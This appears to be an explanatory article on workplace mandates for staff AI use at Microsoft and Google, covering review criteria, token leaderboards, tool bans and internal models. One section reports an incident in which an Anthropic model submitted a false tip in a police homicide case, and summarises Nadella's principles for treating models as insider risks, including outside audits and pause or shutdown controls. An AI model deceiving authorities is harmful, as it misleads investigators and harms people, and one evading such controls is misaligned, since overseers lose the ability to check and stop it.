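# Workplace mandates for staff use of AI tools at frontier technology companies

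## What an AI-use mandate is and how the public knows about it

An AI-use mandate is an employer's expectation that staff use AI tools in their work, backed by a target, a criterion in performance reviews, a required default or a ban on alternatives. Many kinds of employers now have one. Mandates at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, are a special case because the employer also makes the tool. Since 2025, several of these companies have moved from offering AI tools to expecting, counting and sometimes requiring their use. *Google, Meta, Amazon* (Barth, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report as showing large technology firms in "active enforcement mode" by March 2026.

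AI-use mandates have drawn attention for two reasons. A firm that rewards AI use may get more use without getting more work done. A firm whose staff rely on a model that nobody outside the firm has seen may also find it hard to withdraw that model when a safety problem turns up.

### What the tools do

An AI assistant answers requests one at a time. For example, an office worker can paste in a long report, ask for a summary, and decide what to do with the result. Google has encouraged non-technical staff to use AI to draft strategy documents and analyse sales calls, according to People Matters, a human-resources publication citing a Business Insider report.

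An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or email. Given a bug report, a coding agent can search a program's files for the likely cause, edit the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again before handing a proposed change to an engineer. How much of this happens without a person varies widely. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a guide for engineering managers, lists planning, design, testing, code review and deployment as work agents can do, and attributes this to models that can sustain increasingly long tasks. Meta (2026) described agents that find and fix performance faults in the software running on its servers. Meta says they cut hours of manual investigation to minutes and have recovered hundreds of megawatts of power.

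Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Developers count and bill model use in tokens, so employers already have a measure of how much AI each employee uses. Agents use far more tokens than assistants do because they reread files and their own earlier steps. Some employers now require each employee to use a specific number of tokens, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Arvind Karunakaran, a management scholar at Stanford, says in the same report that "you can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value."

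### What hangs on a performance review

In a performance review, managers rate an employee's work over the past half-year or year, and the company uses the rating to set bonuses and decide on promotions and dismissals. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) describes Meta's system for 2026, Checkpoint, using internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Meta expected to rate about 20% of staff "Outstanding", with twice the base bonus, and 70% "Excellent", with 115% of it. About 7% would be rated "Needs Improvement" and get at most 50%, and about 3% would get no bonus. An employee whose rating fell from "Excellent" to "Needs Improvement" would therefore lose more than half the bonus.

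Employees can also lose their jobs over low ratings. Meta cut about 3,600 workers in February 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had described the cuts as performance-based, but Fortune (2025) found some who said their reviews had been good, including one with a midyear rating of "exceeds expectations". Under an earlier system, Google asked managers to rate 6% of employees, roughly 10,000 people, as low performers, up from 2%. Victor reported in *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers* that managers could use those ratings to withhold bonuses and stock grants or to push people out. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consultancy Accenture had tied eligibility for promotion to AI use, according to 虎嗅网's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on mandates at Chinese and Western firms. Including AI use in performance reviews can therefore affect an employee's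 income even where nobody has set a quota.

### Grades of pressure

Employers press staff to use AI with very different force. From lightest to heaviest, the grades run roughly as follows.

- Encouragement leaves the choice with the employee. In 2025 Google offered courses, toolkits and learning sessions on an internal site, "AI Savvy Google", which Slashdot's *Google Execs Say Employees Have To Be More AI Savvy* mentioned in passing.
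- With a stated expectation, a manager declares AI use to be part of the job. Julia Liuson, the president of Microsoft's developer division, wrote to managers in 2025 that "using AI is no longer optional", in an email that HR Grapevine (2025) quoted from Business Insider.
- A numerical target puts a figure on use. One large organisation within Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, a digest of another Business Insider report.
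- Under a review criterion, AI use counts towards an employee's rating. The language-learning company Duolingo announced one in 2025 and gave it up within a year, as Munis (2026), in *‘I’m not going to force you’*, reported.
- A required default workflow makes AI the normal way to do a task. The Chinese workplace-software firm DingTalk forbids staff to write documents or take notes themselves and requires AI to generate the content throughout, 虎嗅网 reported.
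- A ban on outside tools confines staff to the employer's own. Megan Kacholia, an engineering vice president at Google, told software engineers by email to code only with the company's AI tools and to seek approval before using external ones for anything else, according to The American Bazaar.

Encouragement does not count as a mandate, and a stated expectation counts only when there is some means of enforcing it. Liuson's email is a borderline case because she also asked managers to make AI use part of their "holistic reflections" on each person's performance, but Microsoft was reportedly still only considering a formal metric.

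The order is rough because one policy can combine several grades. At one internet company in Shenzhen, programmers must have AI generate more than 80% of their code, and those who miss that figure get a lower quarterly rating, so it is both a target and a review criterion. A target can also go untracked. Meta's Scalable Machine Learning organisation had a goal of 50% to 80% AI-assisted code for February 2026, but a senior engineering manager there said, "We are not tracking this via metrics." A ban on outside tools limits which AI tools staff can use but doesn't set how much they must use them. It most affects staff who already have to use AI and may now use only what their employer makes.

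### Which model staff are told to use

An instruction to "use AI" can refer to three different things. One is a released model, which the public can buy or use, so outsiders can test it too. Many engineers at Meta and Microsoft have used Claude, their competitor Anthropic's model, although both companies were trying to reduce that use by October 2026, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*.

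An internal tool is software that a company builds only for its staff. It typically provides an interface to a model and connects the model to the company's code, documents and permissions. The model may be one the company has released, one it has not released, or a rival's.

An unreleased model is one that its developer uses internally but has not yet made available to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety research organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, describes more recent cases. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", and made substantial internal use of Opus 4.7 before releasing it. OpenAI staff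 used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5.

The boundaries between the three are not fixed. An engineer may start using an unreleased model in spring and still be using it in the same way when it goes on general sale in summer. Staff use can also help train the next model. The Information reported that Meta has asked thousands of engineers to work with its in-house coding agent, MetaCode, and correct its mistakes, and that Meta will use those corrections to train an upcoming model with the internal name "Watermelon".

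Press reports seldom make clear which of the three is at issue, partly because companies use ambiguous terms. "Internal AI tools" suggests software that a company made for itself, but Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, took the phrase in the Microsoft case to include competitors' products. One Meta target lists two internal tools, DevMate and Metamate, alongside Google's Gemini, a rival's model family, without distinguishing them. An internal tool's name also doesn't identify the model it runs on, which engineers can change without renaming the tool. Companies also have reason to keep quiet. Stix and colleagues argue that a developer racing to build the most capable systems gains by hiding its progress, and they quote the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment from 2025: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

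Internal deployment, in its plain sense, is the use of a model by the staff or systems of the company that built it. Stix and colleagues define it more narrowly, as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Meta's safety framework similarly refers to models available only to Meta personnel. The plain definition covers a Google engineer who codes with a publicly released Gemini model, but the narrow one does not. Neither covers a Meta engineer who uses Claude, since Anthropic built Claude. A mandate may therefore involve no internal deployment, and a company can deploy a model internally without requiring anyone to use it.

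Pistillo treats "internal deployment" as an umbrella term. The company's exclusive access to the model may last a few weeks or the model's whole life. The model may work in personnel, legal affairs or research, handling small self-contained jobs or, in future, running large parts of the company's workflow by itself. Pistillo also warns against confusing the term with "deployer" in the European Union's AI Act. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Companies and researchers generally use "internal deployment" more broadly, and whether the Act covers it remains an open question.

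### The reasons companies give

Executives mostly justify the pressure on staff by citing productivity and competition. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff at a 2025 meeting that "we are competing with other companies in the world" and that only those that became more efficient through AI would keep up. He said Google's engineers had become 10% more productive since the company introduced its internal tools, according to The Hans India's *Google Pushes Employees to Adopt AI or Risk Falling Behind*. Companies that sell AI also want to test their own products, which the industry calls dogfooding, and Meta has openly told its engineers that their use of MetaCode is meant to improve its models. A journalist at 虎嗅网 suggests that a developer that has spent heavily on a tool needs wide adoption inside the company before it can sell the tool outside, and suspects that much of the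 pressure comes from managers' fear of missing out. Both points are the journalist's interpretations, though plausible.

### How the public knows

Much of what outsiders know about these mandates comes from documents that companies never meant to publish, and the rest varies in quality.

A company's own publications are the firmest evidence of what it claims. Google has stated on its blog that AI helps generate 30% of its new code, which engineers then review and approve. Outsiders cannot verify the figure, and a page that offers "14 real-world examples" of staff using AI is unlikely to mention quotas. System cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, are among the few public sources on the daily use of unreleased models. They mention staff use only in passing, and the public sees them only once the model is released. Pistillo pieced together the recent cases from such mentions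 and wrote only that the models "appear" to have been in internal use.

Leaked memos and internal documents show an instruction's exact words, who sent it and to whom. They can also reveal motives that a company would not advertise. For example, The Information reviewed guidelines in which Meta limited some engineers' use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because it feared that the tools' output would end up in its training data and cause trouble with the two suppliers. A memo cannot establish whether anyone obeyed it or whether it still applies, and a memo from one division is not company policy. Liuson ran Microsoft's developer tools, but headlines about "Microsoft staff" applied Liuson's email to a company many times larger. Reporters also learn most about firms whose employees talk to them, so the absence of a leaked mandate is only weak evidence that none exists.

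Company spokespeople speak on the record, but usually in general terms. When Fortune asked about Checkpoint, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company was changing its review system and "placing greater emphasis on rewarding outstanding performance". This is good evidence for the change, but the leaked documents are still the only source for the bonus percentages.

Unnamed employees can describe pressure that nobody wrote down. The weekly quotas for AI use in some Google sales roles are known only because two salespeople told Business Insider about them, describing them as informal. Such accounts are often the only evidence of what a manager said, but two people cannot establish how common a practice is in a company of Google's size. Reporters also combine sources. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter, quotes a Reuters account of Meta's plan to have AI take over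 much of its employees' daily work, which Reuters based on "one internal planning document" and "three people familiar with the project". Readers can't tell which details came from the document and which from memory, and even a perfect account of the document would show only what Meta planned.

Most people learn about these mandates second-hand. Business Insider is the only source of the best-known reports on Microsoft, Google and Meta, so ten articles that repeat one of its stories are still one piece of evidence. Details can also change in the retelling. HR Grapevine and Davis both wrote that Microsoft was considering a formal metric for AI use. Sharma, in *Microsoft makes AI usage mandatory in employee evaluations*, describes the same email as a directive to managers to "incorporate formal metrics", which goes well beyond what Liuson's quoted words support.

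## Microsoft: AI use becomes part of a manager's judgement

Microsoft's reported mandate began with Julia Liuson's email to managers in June 2025. Over the next 14 months, Microsoft began ranking staff by their AI use, took a popular rival tool away from one large group, and then told its engineers to watch their spending. No clear public evidence shows that it added a formal AI metric to its performance reviews.

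### What Liuson ordered

Carey (2025) reports in *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage* that the email went to only "some" of Microsoft's managers. In it, Liuson compared using AI to collaboration, data-driven thinking and effective communication, and called it "core to every role and every level". Managers usually judge such qualities without counting anything, and Liuson asked them to treat AI use the same way, as part of their overall view of a person's "performance and impact". A manager might note that an engineer had cleared a backlog of bugs with an agent, or had hardly used the tools, and weigh that against everything else. The published extracts contain no minimum level of use.

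Separately, HR Grapevine reported that a formal metric was under consideration for the next fiscal year. That year began in July 2025, so a metric could have followed the email within weeks.

Kumar (2025) mistook the email for a company-wide rule in *'AI is no longer optional'*, which is easy to do given Liuson's phrase "every role and every level".

Accounts also differ on what managers were supposed to weigh. Davis wrote that it was how much time staff spent using AI tools, Kumar wrote that it was how often and how well they used them, and Carey wrote that it was only how well. An engineer who solves a hard problem with one good request would score well on how they used AI but badly on time spent. The quoted words don't make clear which account is right, though "performance and impact" suggests results more than hours.

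### Why Microsoft wanted more use

Business Insider, which obtained the email, reported that Microsoft was worried about low use of Copilot among its own staff. Copilot is Microsoft's brand for a family of AI products that includes an assistant for office work and GitHub Copilot, a coding tool from Microsoft's code-hosting service, GitHub.

Other figures from 2025 seem to show high use. Microsoft claimed that 91% of its engineering teams used GitHub Copilot, according to clawdbytes (2026), an unsigned summary of reporting by The Verge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that up to 30% of the company's code was written with AI. These figures can be consistent with low use, because a team may count as a user when only a few of its members open the tool, and neither figure covers the office assistant.

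Low use among its own staff is awkward for a vendor. Employees who work with a product every day find its faults before customers do, and customers may wonder why they should pay for something the vendor's own engineers avoid. A mandate can raise usage without improving the product. If engineers avoid Copilot because another tool suits them better, Microsoft gets bug reports from compulsory use but learns little about whether customers would choose Copilot.

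Kumar wrote that managers were to look at use of Microsoft's own tools, but Davis wrote that competitors' tools counted too, without naming any. If Davis is right, an engineer could have satisfied a manager without opening Copilot, and the email would have encouraged AI use in general but done little for the product that Microsoft was reportedly worried about.

### Claude Code comes and goes

Microsoft expanded its staff's choice of AI tools before reducing it. In December 2025 it began giving developers, project managers and designers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*. The Decoder reported that thousands of Microsoft's developers used it.

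In May 2026 Microsoft started cancelling most of those licences in Experiences and Devices, the group responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365. It told engineers there to move by the end of the fiscal year in June to GitHub Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot run by typing commands in a terminal. Reports of the cancellation go back to The Verge, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Microsoft's official reason for the cancellations was to reduce the number of overlapping tools. Unnamed sources said that saving money before the fiscal year closed was a major reason. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, also saw the cancellations as a sign that pushing staff to use AI had become expensive. Both reasons could be true, and Microsoft may also have wanted its engineers to test Copilot CLI, which lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular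 with staff. The company was asking engineers for bug reports and feedback before the June deadline. The move gave GitHub a large group of demanding testers, but engineers had to work with the weaker tool in the meantime.

Engineers who lost Claude Code could still use Claude models through Microsoft's Copilot CLI, which also offered OpenAI's models and some "internal-only models", according to clawdbytes. The mention of internal-only models suggests that some Microsoft staff code with models that outsiders cannot test, but there is no sign that Microsoft required anyone to choose them. The Information reported that by October 2026 Microsoft was trying to reduce its staff's reliance on Claude models as well.

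### Counting use without a known metric

Since January 2026, Microsoft has had an internal leaderboard of the employees who use the most tokens, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. A Microsoft engineer told its author, Gergely Orosz, about dashboards that track AI use, tokens and the percentage of code written by AI. The engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, admitted to tokenmaxxing, which means using as many tokens as possible to look productive. One method was to have an agent prototype features that the engineer never intended to build.

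The leaderboard ranked people across the whole company, which shows that counting had also spread well beyond Liuson's division. Its top five included some of Microsoft's most senior engineers, who had generally written little code before. Some vice presidents made the top 20 despite spending much of the day in meetings. Agents may have made it practical for such people to build software again, or the ranking may simply reward whoever runs the most agents, and token counts cannot show which explanation is right.

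A visible ranking can pressure staff even if it is not part of their reviews. The engineer was afraid of being seen to use "too little AI", but did not describe a quota or a lower rating. Meta, by contrast, made employees' results with AI a criterion in performance reviews in 2026.

There is little evidence that AI use affected anyone's pay at Microsoft. According to Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026), the New York Times reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had cut one employee's stock award partly over AI experimentation. Claude wrote that page, which warns readers to check its sources. Even if it is accurate, one award does not establish a policy of tying pay to AI use.

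Microsoft made two changes to its review system in 2026 that could have let it add an AI criterion. *'Retired'* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported that in August the company was overhauling performance management and dropping Perspectives, its tool for feedback from colleagues. In November Arun Ulagaratchagan, who runs the cloud computing division, Azure, sent staff a memo on new pay rules, which Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* (2026) linked to competition in AI. Neither change shows that Microsoft adopted the metric it had considered in 2025, because a company can make its reviews tougher in response to AI competition without rating people on how much AI they use.

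### A limit on spending

By August 2026, Jay Parikh, an executive vice president at Microsoft, had written in an internal email that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for" and that staff should concentrate on results for customers and the business. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* first reported the email, which an anonymous employee had shared with the publication. ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* misprinted "not" as "now", reversing Parikh's meaning.

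Microsoft made a cheaper OpenAI model the default for internal work, and ITPro gave GPT-5.6 as an example of the new defaults. Token budgets had also been in place for every division since July, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. The article calls these budgets both "targets" and "caps", so it is unclear whether a division that runs out has to stop. Many engineers had been using hundreds to a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens a month. The price of a token had fallen by roughly 98% since late 2022, but companies' AI bills had tripled because agents use far more tokens.

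The budgets suggest that Microsoft no longer thought every extra token was worth its price. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, had made a similar point about the whole industry in July, writing in *Optimizing the frontier* (Suleyman, 2026) that the next big focus would be performance per token. The employee who leaked the email called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft could not afford unlimited use of AI by its own staff. That goes too far for a company whose latest quarterly profit had beaten expectations.

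Parikh did not drop the expectation that staff use AI, and Microsoft still said it wanted to be an "AI-first" company. An engineer could now be criticised for using too little AI or for using it wastefully. Unlike a leaderboard, a manager's overall judgement can account for both.

### Buyouts and an open letter

Pressure to change how people work continued through the autumn. On October 26, 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce, and said it expected fewer than 5% of them to accept. Nadella later said on Orosz's podcast that not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" on AI, and that people who felt stuck in their team could "vote with your feet". Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*, took this as a message to staff who do not want to change, but it could equally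 apply to people who want to change and whose teams have not. Either way, the remark suggests that Nadella expected the whole company to adopt AI and thought parts of it had not.

Nadella's model for the future is the 11-developer team behind Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365. The developers direct AI agents that do most of the work. "They build a software factory that builds the product," Nadella said in November. Performance reviews on a team like that no longer need a separate item for AI use, because nobody could do the job without it.

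In early November, a group of current and former staff circulated an open letter saying that "enforced adoption of AI tools" was making their morale, work and products worse. Kerr (2026), in *Joyless and demoralizing*, reported that they wanted leaders to rethink a "speed-at-all-costs" policy. Kanchwala, in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'*, listed workloads, reorganisations and the company's climate commitments among their other complaints. The letter is good evidence that some people at Microsoft felt AI use was compulsory by late 2026, but it does not show how many agreed or which rule they had in mind.

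### Nadella's argument about insiders

On October 10, 2026, between Parikh's email and the buyouts, Nadella published an essay on X about the risks of the models that companies were adopting. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote. The essay followed a series of incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, according to *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

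Nadella concluded that companies should treat an advanced AI model as an insider risk, the security term for a person with legitimate access who could do serious damage. He reasoned that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but cannot yet trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its weights, the numbers set during training. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. A model need not be malicious to be a risk, since any capable insider can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control.

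Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, set out the seven principles that follow:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
- Companies should keep testing whole systems, including against attacks.
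- The company, and not the model's supplier, should decide what a model can access and do.
- Audits should not rely on the model under review.
- An authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task.
- Companies should tell the people affected when a system fails.

Nadella also called it "non-negotiable" that a model's reasoning be open to inspection, but said this is not enough, because nobody knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably true. The controls therefore have to be outside the model. Microsoft sells software for governing and monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which is a reason to examine the argument closely.

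### Whether the two policies fit

In principle, a company can ask its staff to use AI heavily and still distrust the models, because how much work a model does is separate from how much authority it has. Nadella repeated the insider-risk argument in Sydney in November, and Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, argued that the argument gives companies no reason to slow down. A bank can give a brilliant analyst plenty of work without giving them signing rights over its treasury account. Likewise, an engineer could use a coding agent all day in an isolated copy of a program, where it cannot reach customers' data.

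Microsoft's choice of tools is partly consistent with the rule against depending on one model. Moving engineers to Copilot CLI left them with fewer tools, but they could still choose among several suppliers' models. A cheap default tends to reduce the variety of models they use, because many people never change a default.

Supervision is harder to reconcile with heavy use. An emergency brake helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong, and 11 developers cannot watch every step of the agents that do most of their work. The records, tests and outside audits that Nadella recommends would catch some of what they miss, though often after the fact. Nadella was advising companies in general, and it is not publicly known how far Microsoft applies the seven principles to its own engineers' agents.

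An engineer who stops an agent halfway through a task, or does a sensitive job by hand, uses fewer tokens and produces less AI-written code. On a dashboard of AI use, this engineer looks the same as one who ignores the tools. A manager who knows the work can tell them apart and give credit for stopping the agent. Liuson's original instruction therefore fits Nadella's argument better than the later leaderboard does.

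## Google: from encouragement to required use of internal agents

Google increased its pressure on staff to use AI tools between early 2025 and April 2026. It first advised the people who build its Gemini models to use such tools, then pressed sales staff and other non-engineers to do so, and later demanded that the Gemini team use agents for complex work. For most of that period, Google barred most of its staff from rival coding tools that some of its engineers preferred.

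### From advice to performance reviews

In early 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to the Gemini team that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human mental abilities. The New York Times reported on the memo, and 9to5Google quoted him as saying the team had to become the world's most efficient coders and AI scientists "by using our own A.I." Brin also recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Ma (2025) in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*. Using AI was one part of a general appeal to work harder, and the quoted passages contain no targets or threats of penalties.

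Megan Kacholia's email, also from 2025, was more like a rule, restricting software engineers to Google's own AI tools for coding. Google also added AI use to the formal job requirements of some software engineers, according to People Matters' summary of Business Insider reporting.

Sundar Pichai extended this message to all employees at the July 2025 all-hands meeting, saying that they had to use AI daily for Google to move forward. Managers then started asking people to demonstrate how they used it. Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More* reports that several employees told Business Insider about these requests and predicted that the demonstrations would become part of performance reviews. Google said in August 2025 that AI use did not count in reviews.

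By February 2026 the employees' prediction had come true for at least some staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would grade some engineering roles on AI adoption. Two non-technical workers told Business Insider that AI use would count in their assessments, called Googler Reviews, and certain teams were adding AI expectations to role profiles. Particle.news' *Big Tech Starts Scoring Staff on AI Use* reported that managers could decide how much weight to give AI use. In April a former employee told Bloomberg that AI use was a factor in reviews, in a story The Star carried as *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). This evidence comes from press reports and a few unnamed people, and Google has published no such rule. The accounts all describe a policy change after August 2025, but they do not show how many employees it covers or whether it has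 changed anyone's rating.

Around the same time, Google offered severance pay to people in certain roles in parts of its Global Business Organization, which handles advertising and sales. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, wrote in an internal memo that the company wanted teams that were "all in" on AI and that people in these roles who weren't ready for that could take the offer and leave, according to Bizz Buzz's *Google asks employees to align with AI vision*. Although the offer was voluntary, a salesperson who read it shortly before hearing that AI use would count in reviews could reasonably conclude that reluctance to use AI would hurt their career at Google.

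### Quotas, training and a leaderboard

Two salespeople described weekly quotas for using internal AI systems that record calls and take notes automatically. A salesperson only has to switch the system on for enough calls to meet such a quota, so meeting it does not show whether anyone read the notes or sold more because of them.

In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had an internal leaderboard for use of Jetski, its engineers' main AI coding tool. *Google Top Internal Dev Tools* (flyingsky, 2026), a personal blog post, described Jetski as the internal version of Antigravity, a platform for coding with agents. Google released Antigravity in 2025, after paying $2.4 billion for staff and technology from the startup Windsurf.

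Accounts of that report disagree about whom the leaderboard ranks. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* describes a ranking of teams. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026) describes tracking of employees and attributes the leaderboard to two sources. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) also says Google is looking for the employees who use Jetski most aggressively. A team ranking mostly puts pressure on managers and can hide an engineer who seldom opens the tool, whereas an individual ranking identifies that engineer by name. Several outlets compared the leaderboard with Meta's, which counts tokens.

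A subheading in the Wallstreetcn article states that Google includes tool use in performance reviews, but the text below it contains no evidence for this. None of these accounts links a place on the Jetski leaderboard to anyone's rating or pay. Managers with discretion over reviews could still consider an employee's place on it. Particle.news reported that large technology companies in general log individual AI activity for use in performance decisions.

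Some teams outside Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that develops Gemini, also required their engineers to attend AI training. Bloomberg's sources said some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all, and training may have been more useful to them than ranking. Some of the resistance was about code quality. Former employees described a clash between AI researchers who wanted to move as fast as possible and senior engineers with exacting standards.

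The former employee who spoke to Bloomberg about reviews also said that people often hit capacity limits on the tools, because teams at Google compete for computing power. A manager who judges engineers by their use of Jetski may therefore penalise some who wanted to use it more but could not.

Outsiders and Google's leaders argued publicly about how far adoption had gone. In April 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge wrote that Google had fallen behind and, after an industry-wide hiring freeze of more than 18 months, had no newcomers to point this out. Addy Osmani replied on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, called Yegge's post "completely false". Willison (2026) collected the exchange and noted that Yegge repeated the criticism a week later. Osmani's figure, a public statement from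 the company, shows that agents were in wide use. It does not show how much Google's engineers had changed the way they work, because it counts an engineer who runs one small task a week the same as one who works through agents all day.

### Brin's memo of April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. At a town hall that month, Brin told hundreds of employees that Google DeepMind had to move faster, according to a person who spoke to Reuters for its August report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. The Information also reported in April on a memo from Brin to DeepMind staff. "To win the final sprint, we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution," he wrote, referring to a model's ability to work as an agent. He added that Google had to turn its models into "primary developers" of code.

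Brin wrote that "every Gemini engineer must be forced to use internal agents for complex, multistep tasks", according to AIChief's *Sergey Brin*, a short item based on The Verge's account of the report. Other outlets paraphrased this more gently. The Decoder wrote that Brin "required" the use of agents, and heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* said that he "urged" employees to use them "mandatorily". The original wording implies that Brin expected reluctance and wanted managers to override it.

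The rule applied only to engineers who work on Gemini, and only to complex tasks, so it was narrower than many headlines suggested. An engineer could still correct a typing error by hand, but would have to use an agent to, say, restructure a data pipeline and test the result. This makes the rule a required default workflow, which puts more pressure on staff than the review criterion that Google applied elsewhere. The reported extracts include no deadline, penalty or definition of a complex task.

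Brin's authority to issue such an order was also unusual. He no longer holds an executive title, and one of Reuters' sources said he uses his implicit power as a co-founder to direct resources towards what he thinks is important. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, did have formal authority and was working on the same coding effort. It is not publicly known whether managers enforced the rule.

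In his 2025 memo, Brin wanted engineers to code more efficiently with AI's help, but by the 2026 memo he wanted the models to do most of the development, leaving engineers to set tasks and check results.

### Why Google wanted its own agents in use

Requiring the Gemini team to use Google's agents means that the people who can fix the agents also use them. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to move a service to a new database. The agent might edit 30 files correctly, then misread a test error and spend an hour fixing the wrong component. The engineer can see where it went wrong, and colleagues who train the model can turn the failure into a test or a training example. A Google spokesperson has said that using internal coding tools is "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development".

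Required use affects what Google can learn from its engineers. Volunteers tend to use an agent for work it already does well, while engineers who would rather avoid it may try it on work where it fails. But an engineer who resents the rule can satisfy it with easy jobs and report nothing. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that a company that wins at coding this year gets "the raw data" it needs for more capable models next year. His point supports having many users, whether they are staff or customers. Google had fewer outside users to learn from because its coding products were spread over half a dozen brands and some developers left them out of their comparisons.

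In the same month, Google formed what The Information called a strike team to improve Gemini's coding. Its leader is Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran the first and largest stage of Gemini's training. Brin and Kavukcuoglu were also directly involved. The team focuses on long tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, that require a model to read many files and work out what the user wants.

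Google was also relying more on models trained on its private code. Most of the company's code, including that of Search, YouTube and Ads, sits in a single enormous repository. Engineers manage it with Google's own system, Piper, while most programmers elsewhere use a public system called Git. Google's code therefore looks very different from the public code on which developers usually train coding agents. A general-purpose agent can handle the programming language but lacks knowledge of Google's internal tools and conventions. Further training on the private code supplies some of that knowledge.

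Google cannot release the resulting models, because the code contains trade secrets and a model can sometimes reproduce its training data. The models are supposed to help the public indirectly, by speeding up the engineers who build the next Gemini. TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* cautioned that customers might not see the strike team's work at first. An agent that has learned to work with Piper may be no better at working with a customer's code in git, so success inside Google is weak evidence of a better product.

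A model trained on Google's private code may never be released outside the company. In his public reply to Yegge, Osmani confirmed that engineers had "custom models" for their daily work, along with Google's own versions of Antigravity and other tools. It is not known whether the agents in Brin's memo ran on these models. If they did, Google was requiring some of its most important engineers to use models that outsiders might never get to test.

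Brin told staff that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In this plan, Google would combine a strong coding agent with AI that can solve mathematical problems and run experiments, and together they would take over much of the work of AI researchers. The engineers who had to use agents were therefore helping to test a way of automating their own jobs. Reuters also reported that Brin had been pushing resources towards recursive self-improvement.

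### Claude for some engineers

In January 2026 one of Google's principal engineers publicly called rival Anthropic's Claude Code "impressive work", according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams*. In April The Information reported that researchers inside Google thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Google's.

Google banned Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for most employees on security grounds, according to Bloomberg. A coding agent normally sends the files it is working on to its supplier's servers, and both suppliers compete with Google. Employees could request an exception if they had a business case. Three former employees said that some DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini, Google's competitor to Claude. This was compatible with the reported wording of Brin's memo, which required internal agents for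 complex tasks but did not forbid others.

The exception caused resentment. When staff asked about equal access, one proposal was to take Claude away from everyone. DeepMind objected strongly, and several of its engineers reportedly threatened to leave, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026). The threat is less certain than the ban, which Bloomberg reported directly, because it comes from a newsletter's summary.

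A company that requires staff to use a weaker in-house tool accepts slower work now in the hope of a better tool later. At Google, the burden fell mainly on engineers outside DeepMind. They faced growing pressure to use AI, had to use a tool that some of them thought inferior, and sometimes could not run it because capacity had run out. DeepMind's engineers were harder to replace and could bargain for Claude. "You want the best people to use the best tool, even inside Google," one former employee told Bloomberg. But these engineers were also the best able to diagnose Gemini's failures, and Google's own agent went untested on each task they gave to Claude.

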